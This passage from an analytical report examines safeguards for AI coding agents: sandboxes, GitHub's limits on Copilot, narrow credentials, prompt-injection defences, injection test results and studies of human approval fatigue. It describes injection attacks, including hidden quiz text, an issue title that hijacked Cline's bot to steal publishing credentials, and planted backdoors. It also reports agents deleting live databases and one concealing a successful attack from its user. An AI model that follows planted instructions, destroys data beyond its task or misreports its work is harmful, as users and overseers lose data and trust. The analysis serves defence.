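OpenAI released a comparable mode for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026, but Codex runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default, and on a user's own computer the operating system limits which files it can touch, typically to the current project. The agent needs approval only to go beyond these limits, for instance to download something from the web.

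With Auto-review, a separate agent decides on these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that only the reviewer changes and the sandbox stays the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

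A high approval rate is weak evidence of safety, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tested Auto-review on artificial overeager actions, and it caught 90.3% of them. This doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's classifier, which missed 17% of a different set, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones and Auto-review handles only the actions that would leave the sandbox. OpenAI's testers also misled Auto-review in some cases, and the company says it should not be treated as a guarantee.

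A sandbox is more predictable than a classifier because it doesn't depend on judging each action. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if deleting it seems like a good idea. But sandboxes need maintenance. Anthropic, whose users can combine a sandbox with auto mode, notes that each new capability has to be configured and that tasks can't be fully isolated if they need the network or the rest of the computer. A team that needs many exceptions has to keep deciding which are worth the risk.

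### GitHub's rules for agent pull requests

GitHub controls the repository, so it can enforce its own limits. It applies the tightest ones to Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's side instead of on a developer's computer. According to GitHub, only people with write access (the right to change the repository's code) can start this agent. The agent can push to only one branch, a new one or the branch of the pull request it is working on. It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review.

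GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that the person who asked Copilot for the work can't give a required approval either, so another reviewer has to approve it. In a team of two, each person therefore has to review everything the other asks Copilot to write. The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals.

Since September 2026, the other reviewer can be GitHub's Copilot instead of a person. Administrators can let an approval from Copilot's automated reviewer count towards the required number, and can choose which files it may approve (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). GitHub leaves this option off by default.

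GitHub also holds back automatic builds and tests (CI) on code that Copilot pushes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". It does this because a CI job runs the agent's code and may hold credentials. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledges that this delays test results and lets administrators turn the requirement off. It warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets.

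The delay is somewhat less serious than it sounds because the agent runs the project's tests in its own temporary environment before asking for a review, as GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) describes. It also scans its code for security flaws, vulnerable packages and exposed passwords, and tries to fix what it finds. These scans add time too, but administrators can switch off slow ones.

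A firewall limits the agent's internet access. By default, it allows connections to GitHub and a recommended list of sites, mostly public collections of software packages. If the firewall blocks a request, a warning in the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then decide whether the agent needed that site, but by then the agent may have finished without it. GitHub says the firewall protects against common scenarios and is not a comprehensive security solution.

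Teams can change several of these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CI on the agent's code | Waits for a person's click | Repository administrators |
| Approval by Copilot's reviewer | Doesn't count | Enterprise, organisation or repository administrators |
| Internet access | Firewall with a recommended list | Organisation owners, or repository administrators if the owners let them |
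| Security scans of the agent's code | On | Repository administrators |

Until April 2026, organisations couldn't manage the Copilot cloud agent's firewall for all their repositories at once. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced central settings, but the firewall is still configured separately for each repository unless an organisation changes this default.

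Agent Merge, a newer feature in the Copilot app, lets a user decide to merge a pull request before the final code exists. Once the user turns it on, the agent fixes failing tests, responds to review comments and merges the change as soon as the repository's rules allow. Teams that use Agent Merge have good reason to turn on GitHub's setting that cancels an approval when new code is pushed, although each late fix then needs another review.

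Many of these rules apply only to Copilot. Claude Code or Codex on a developer's computer often uses that developer's GitHub login, so GitHub treats its pushes as the developer's. These agents are still bound by rules that apply to everyone, including Copilot, such as a requirement that changes to a protected branch go through a pull request with a passing CI run and an approving review. GitHub also recommends requiring a named team to approve any edit to the files that configure an agent, including those that set its instructions or connections.

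### Narrow credentials and separate production accounts

Repository rules can't stop an agent from deleting a database at a hosting company. A team has to limit the agent's credentials to prevent that. At PocketOS, a token restricted to the test system would have stopped the deletion. Spending limits on agents' payment cards are a similar control.

GitHub applies this principle to stored secrets by keeping those meant for the Copilot agent apart from those meant for CI. The agent can't read the CI secrets during its sessions, so a team can leave the deployment key with CI and give the agent only a key for downloading packages. Somebody has to create both keys, decide what each one may do and replace them when they expire. If the agent's key permits too little, the agent stops halfway through a task.

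The strongest version is to keep the live system in a separate production account whose credentials are nowhere on the agent's machine. Replit moved in this direction after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data. Separation has more drawbacks than a narrow token. The team needs a second environment that resembles the live one closely enough to test in, usually with artificial data, and bugs that appear only with real data become harder for an agent to reproduce. When a task requires a change to the live system, a person or a tightly limited deployment job has to make it, and the agent has to wait until that is done.

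## How can hostile text redirect an agent, and what limits the damage?

A coding agent receives both its user's request and a stranger's bug report as text, and it can mistake the report for an instruction. The strongest models of 2026 resist nearly all such attacks in some tests, but those tests can't show that a determined attacker would fail. The harm from a successful attack depends on the data, credentials and network connections the agent has.

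### How an agent mistakes content for instructions

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent will read so that the agent takes it as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that this can work because models, which are useful because they follow instructions written in plain language, can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

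The harness joins the user's request, the team's standing instructions and everything the agent has read into one long sequence of tokens. An ordinary computer can mark part of its memory as data and block anything stored there from running. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) points out that a language model has no such barrier. Developers can put markers around outside text or tell the model to ignore any orders in it. This makes attacks harder but doesn't remove the weakness, because the model still has to read the text to do the task.

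*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration. Claude and Codex each received an algebra quiz and a request for a worked answer sheet. The file also contained an extra problem in text that a person looking at the page couldn't see. Both agents noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The hidden text changed their work, though what it added was close to the task they had been given. An order to email out a customer list would be easier to recognise as unrelated to the task.

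Coding agents read a lot of material that outsiders can write, including tickets, web pages, messages and the documentation of packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. When a new ticket starts an agent automatically, anyone who can file a ticket can give the agent instructions before an employee reads them. In one attack, according to AgentWiki's *Lethal trifecta*, text in the title of a GitHub issue redirected an AI bot that sorted issues for the coding tool Cline. The attack led to stolen publishing credentials and a malicious release of the product.

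*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To count as successful, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate in coding tasks was 2.5%, lower than in the other kinds of work.

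Newer models have replaced most of these models. The contestants also had advantages that real attackers rarely have, since they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, and an attacker may need only one success. The user may also not find out. In Shaw's own test of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, one of 43 attacks succeeded, and the agent reported only that it had finished the user's task.

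### Why more connections raise the stakes

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a hostile text, follow its instructions to fetch private data, and send that data to the attacker.

Suppose the complaint about slow search at the invented holiday-home company had contained hostile text. An agent that could only read and update tickets might have written a misleading comment. With access to the company's database and mail service, the same agent could have emailed the owners' personal details to a stranger.

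Connectors that look safe on their own can be unsafe together. A database tool may hold private data but have no way to send it anywhere, while a web tool can reach any site but has no access to private data. Willison objects that MCP, the connector standard, encourages people to combine such tools. Vendors have usually been quick to fix attacks reported against their own products, often by closing the route through which data could leave. They can't do this when a user combines tools from several companies.

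### What a team gives up by separating them

The safest response is never to give one agent all three properties. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this a design rule by allowing an agent at most two of them within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

| What the agent goes without | How a software team could arrange it | What the team loses |
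|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Let the agent read only text by approved authors | Work from customers' bug reports, unfamiliar packages and most of the web |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Give it public code and artificial data in a sandbox | Work on private code and faults that appear only with real data |
| Outside effects | Cut its connections, or have a person approve each message and change | Unattended runs that finish without waiting |

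Meta gives an example of a coding agent that receives no untrusted content. Because the agent can change live systems inside the company, a filter removes any material whose author the company doesn't trust, and people review complaints that the filter has blocked something harmless. This approach would suit an agent that maintains internal tools but would be a poor fit for Linear's bug-fixing agent, which starts from reports that may come from outsiders.

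Meta's third property also covers changing things, whereas Willison's covers only sending data out. This matters for coding agents because hostile text can target the code itself. Some of the attacks in the competition tried to make an agent add a backdoor, a hidden way into the program, and cutting off the agent's network access doesn't prevent that. Requiring a person to approve the agent's pull request can serve as the supervision Meta asks for, but only if that person reads the code closely enough to notice the backdoor.

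A team can recover some of the lost usefulness by changing an agent's access partway through a session. Meta suggests an agent could start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. For example, a coding agent could read a package's documentation, then work on the company's code. Any hostile text from the first stage would remain in the session's record, though, so it could still influence the code.

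Another approach splits the work between two models. In the "dual-LLM pattern", described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text directly. The other reads the untrusted text but can't use tools and only returns values, such as a date or a version number.

This works well when the planner needs a fact but badly when it needs advice. For example, an agent that may not follow outside instructions can't follow the installation steps in a package's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore describes controlled exceptions, in which a system treats selected outside material as trusted for one purpose. Somebody has to decide which material to trust, and a bad decision exposes the agent to attack again. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools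 to dedicated agents can reduce the loss of usefulness, since the other agents then handle less restricted data.

Meta warns that its rule is no protection against an agent's own mistakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had read no hostile text.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Teams would have less need to accept these losses if models could reliably recognise hostile text. In August 2026 Anthropic published the strongest evidence so far that its agents can. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack Claude Code and Codex with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

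| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, each in auto mode | 0 of 720 per model |
| Recent Claude models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

Auto mode also scans what the agent reads for hostile instructions, but attacks on the Claude models already succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models, and a fall from two successes to none is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds.

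For Codex, the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, so the result doesn't show how widespread the weakness was. Trajectory Labs built its own browser tools for both products, so the tests left out any safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

However, OpenAI's own tests also found that attacks succeeded more often when they reached GPT-5.6 through tools and outside content than through direct chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The gap may have narrowed since then, because the later model GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report.

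### What zero in 720 supports

Zero successes in a test doesn't mean a zero success rate. The Wilson interval, which gave the uncertainty in auto mode's miss rate, also works here. When no attack succeeds, its upper end simplifies to

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

With *z* = 1.96 and *n* = 720, this gives 0.5%. But the formula assumes 720 separate attacks, and Trajectory Labs had only 72. A model that resists a text once will probably resist the same text again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. The effective number of observations is

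*n* = 720 / (1 + 9*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If the runs are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the upper end stays at 0.5%. If they always agree, *r* is 1, only 72 observations remain, and the upper end rises to 5.1%. Halfway between, at *r* = 0.5, it is 2.9%. The auto mode results can't reveal the true value of *r*, because every run ended the same way.

The evaluation therefore supports the claim that these models in auto mode stop about 95% of attacks like the ones tested, and perhaps more than 99%, but it can't establish that they stop every such attack. Willison wrote in 2025 that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade", because attackers can keep trying until something works.

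The words "like the ones tested" also matter because Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. A real attacker could practise on the current version of Claude Code. Shaw cites earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, who beat eight defences more than half the time with attacks designed for each one. Repeated attempts also help attackers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, although none succeeded in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios.

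The attacks were tuned on a Claude model, which also makes the comparison with Codex less certain, and it isn't obvious which product this favours. The attacks might work best on newer Claude models because those resemble the old one, or Anthropic might have trained the newer models to resist attacks that worked on earlier ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution about comparing models in a similar test, whose automated attacker had been trained against Claude. Attacks developed on a strong model can also work on rival models. In the competition, attacks that beat the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on each of the others 44 to 81% of the time.

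Flaws in a benchmark can make an agent look safer or more vulnerable than it is. Shaw audited one benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 hostile texts never reached the agent, which could make a vulnerable agent look safe. The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. This scoring gave a success rate of 21.7%, while the correct figure for the same records was 1.2%. The successes against Codex show that Trajectory Labs' attacks could work, but results from a second laboratory using its own scenarios would be better evidence than more runs of the same 72.

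Willison asked for such independent confirmation the day after Anthropic published. One reason was that auto mode might not recognise a package whose setup instructions look routine but whose installation runs harmful code. A classifier that checks only the command would treat it as an ordinary installation. Willison was also impressed by how effectively recent models get through firewalls when they treat their instructions as coming from a credible source. Willison (2026) reported that outside researchers later got harmful code to run in small trials of auto mode.

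### What limits the damage when detection fails

In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI advises companies to work out the most serious action an agent could complete before another independent decision is needed. Isolation, narrow credentials and a restricted network limit how serious that action can be, but detection does not.

Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can find. Willison endorses running unattended agents in a container or another sandbox that doesn't contain the user's home folder, login keys or cloud credentials. Harmful code from a package would then have little to steal, but it could still affect the rest of the computer through any shared folders.

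The agent still needs some credentials. OpenAI recommends ones that expire soon, work for a single task and stay outside the text the model reads. The system that receives a request from the agent should also check whether the task allows it. A token that a hijacked agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent is stopped, so whoever responds has to cancel the token as well.

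Network limits block routes by which data can leave, but there may be more routes than a team expects. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. A list of approved sites helps only if an attacker can't collect data through any of them, so approving a site where the agent can post public comments is riskier than approving one from which it can only download.

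In OpenAI's guide, an example shows how these limits work together. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The company's rules block both changes, the network limits help contain any attempt to send data out, and the agent's credential lets it propose code but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or put something harmful in its pull request, but the harmful change reaches users only if the remaining checks miss it and somebody merges the pull request.

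## How carefully do people check an agent's individual actions?

Most people check individual actions only lightly, and many don't check them at all. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and a quarter of sessions with a user present start with permission checks turned off. In the largest experiment so far, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. In two smaller experiments with everyday office and travel tasks, people refused harmful requests far more often, especially when the prompt explained what the action would do.

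### How often users approve, refuse and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. At the time, the program asked for approval of each action unless the user changed a setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

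Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but Anthropic reported the two rates separately, so the users who turned off approval may not be the ones who interrupted. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Users also have to interrupt in time to prevent damage, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

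People may be checking less partly because agents have improved. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Nearly half were in software engineering.

| What Claude judged | Share of actions |
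|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A person involved in some way | 73% |
| A person involved, simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person involved, most complex tasks | 67% |
| Irreversible | 0.8% |

Anthropic's researchers checked these judgements and found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the real figures are probably lower. "Involved" also doesn't mean that somebody approved the action. The share of irreversible actions is small, but at that rate an agent would take about four in every 500 actions.

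In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. It also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of users in June had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

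Outside evidence also suggests that some developers give agents broad standing permissions. UpGuard, a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from public GitHub repositories. According to its *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), one developer in five had given agents unrestricted access to take high-risk actions without human oversight. Developers who publish their personal settings may be less careful than most, so the true share could be lower.

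Nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, Auto-review, is not subject to fatigue or boredom, and it approved an even larger share. To find out whether people would notice a rare dangerous request, researchers have to plant one.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

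The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
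|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Adding a check by these testers would have made little difference, since together they and auto mode caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. People and auto mode apparently tend to miss the same commands, so a team can't assume that a casual human check will catch auto mode's mistakes.

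The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. The testers' decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they see more prompts.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who had reached their fiftieth prompt when they saw it may have been clicking faster from the start. Placing the dangerous command at random would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did so.

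### Whether the result holds in real work

With so many testers, the 13.6% has little sampling error, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 12% to 16%. The larger uncertainty is how well the conditions match those of ordinary work.

Developers working on their own projects may refuse more than 13.6% of such commands, because the testers had no stake in the code. A developer who approves the wrong deletion can lose months of work, while a tester in a practice environment might reasonably assume that the command can do no harm. Two other differences could make developers refuse fewer. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and a developer who has used an agent for a year has seen far more than 50 prompts and may approve them with less care. The lack of a stake probably matters most, but the experiment can't show how many more commands developers would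 refuse.

Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product that did better in it. Anthropic hasn't said how many different commands the testers saw. If the vendor used the same few commands many times, the 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements by the classifier, much as the 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs test came from 72 scenarios.

The commands were also plainly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products' automatic checkers on actions that are harder to judge. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. When requests left out limits like this one, Claude Code's checker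 allowed 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (54%). Codex's allowed 78 of 84 (93%), and that of Alibaba's Qwen Code allowed 28 of 35 (80%). Claude Code's checker also blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions.

The checkers usually lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again, the miss rate of Claude Code's checker fell from 67% to 8%. (The 67% comes from a repeat of the original test, in which the checker missed 16 of the 24 actions instead of 13.)

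Human approval could have an advantage here. A project's own developer, unlike a hired tester new to the project, often knows whose files an agent is about to delete, even if the request doesn't identify the owner. Anthropic's experiment therefore left out both the actions that auto mode judges worst and the people best placed to judge them. It provides strong evidence that auto mode beats inattentive approval of obviously dangerous commands, but little evidence of how well a project's own developer would judge an ambiguous one.

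Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users did have something to lose. An AI model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

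The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm was less common in flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%) than in flagged manual sessions (6.3%), but the order could be reversed across all sessions. For example, if the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The order would reverse whenever the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates.

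Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have given their agents different work, so the comparison can't show which mode is safer. It does show that manual approval fails to stop some serious harm in real projects.

### Approval fatigue in independent studies

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and a few cases involved both problems. One of the unclear commands was "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains.

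For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that agents stopped being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

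The 47.7% figure is probably too high, because people are poor judges of their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the code passed the visible checks, participants failed to fix 43 of 71 faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

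An obvious failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the study tested how people check finished code, not approval prompts. If attention fades as quickly with prompts, one alarming request won't keep a developer careful for long.

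In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type without close review. Developers took the most care over reading passwords and other sensitive files, and the least over access to the internet and outside services.

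Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful than others when approving its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore can't assume that its most thorough code reviewer will also notice a bad command.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it isn't explained just by heavy users hearing of more problems and approving more requests. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of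 action without close review more often than other developers did.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers excluded most of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished too quickly, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. But within the survey, developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check the requests they still had to approve less closely. Review of finished code may show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that repeat reviewers of agent pull requests approved more and commented less over time, though better code could also explain this.

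### Whether better questions get better answers

This evidence could mean that approving each action is a poor form of oversight, or that people check well when the question is worth their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which seems to support the second interpretation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A plan or a list of changed lines gives the user much more information.

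But users may reject a plan for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a different database or a simpler design. The 39% figure shows that people read plans, though it doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step. A plan also can't cover what an agent decides later. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task in a test system, and a plan for that task would probably not have included deleting the company's live data.

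*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea more directly with an experiment. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient was approved and the file name looked harmless, but the file contained the full invoice data.

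The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, each with a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
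| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better prompts therefore greatly reduced unsafe approvals, and the volunteers didn't simply refuse everything. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The improvement in the last step, from a log to a clear statement of the consequence, could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

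Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also reported much better checking than Anthropic did. People without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They were much stricter about a public post saying that the user was travelling, which 21% approved, than about a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved.

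These participants had advantages that developers don't have. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. People probably check more carefully when they keep finding problems. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to real work. The three experiments also used different people and tasks, so the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% can't be attributed to clearer wording alone.

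Setting rules in advance didn't help people block unwanted actions in Yan's study. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but when unwanted actions then came up for approval, they approved two thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, a smaller share than the group who were asked to approve each action.

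Some evidence from programming also supports more informative prompts. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them, including destructive commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they were more careful when checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Both results are self-reported, and the developers who inspected the code may have been more careful in general.

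The two conclusions are compatible. Approval works badly when people have to review a long series of raw commands, nearly all harmless, and it seems to work better when requests are few and their effects are clear. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this causes friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in this view, but the evidence mostly supports it. The evidence doesn't count against a narrower requirement, such as having a person approve irreversible actions.

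Checking only the irreversible actions would take far less time than checking them all. At 33 seconds per decision, the median time with the best prompt in Hossain's experiment, checking 500 actions would take more than four and a half hours. If only 0.8% of them are irreversible, checking those four would take about two minutes. Identifying those four is the difficult part. A harness can easily detect that an email is about to be sent, as Google's approval form does, but it may not detect that a storage volume holds a company's live database.

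## How many agent pull requests does a person review?

In the largest public dataset, people commented on only 16% of agent pull requests. But in the repositories for which the dataset also has human pull requests, people commented on 30% of agent pull requests and 31% of human ones. In a small sample from 2026, 56% of merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer. These figures count only pull requests where a person left a comment or verdict. Developers also read agents' code without leaving a record, and nobody has measured how often.

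### Two calculations from the same dataset

The dataset is AIDev, which the studies of merge decisions and later fixes described above also used. It identifies agents by signs such as bot accounts and branch names. The subset that most researchers use contains 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 public repositories with at least 100 stars. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reports that nearly two thirds of these pull requests came from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code, and that most date from the second and third quarters of 2025.

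*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) checked whether each pull request had review comments from people, AI reviewers or both. It then looked separately at the "shared" repositories, for which AIDev has both agent and human pull requests.

| Who commented | All agent pull requests | Agent, shared repositories | Human, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
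| Nobody | 20,621 (61.4%) | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| Only AI | 7,625 (22.7%) | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| People and AI | 4,034 (12.0%) | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| Only people | 1,316 (3.9%) | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
| Total | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

For all agent pull requests, the share with any comment from a person is

(4,034 + 1,316) / 33,596 = 15.9%

On its own, this figure suggests that people mostly ignore agents' work. The shared repositories give a different picture:

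agents: (2,344 + 552) / 9,616 = 30.1%

humans: (798 + 920) / 5,574 = 30.8%

The 0.7 percentage point gap is small enough to be due to chance. People also left no comments on most human pull requests, so a low rate of recorded review is not unique to agents.

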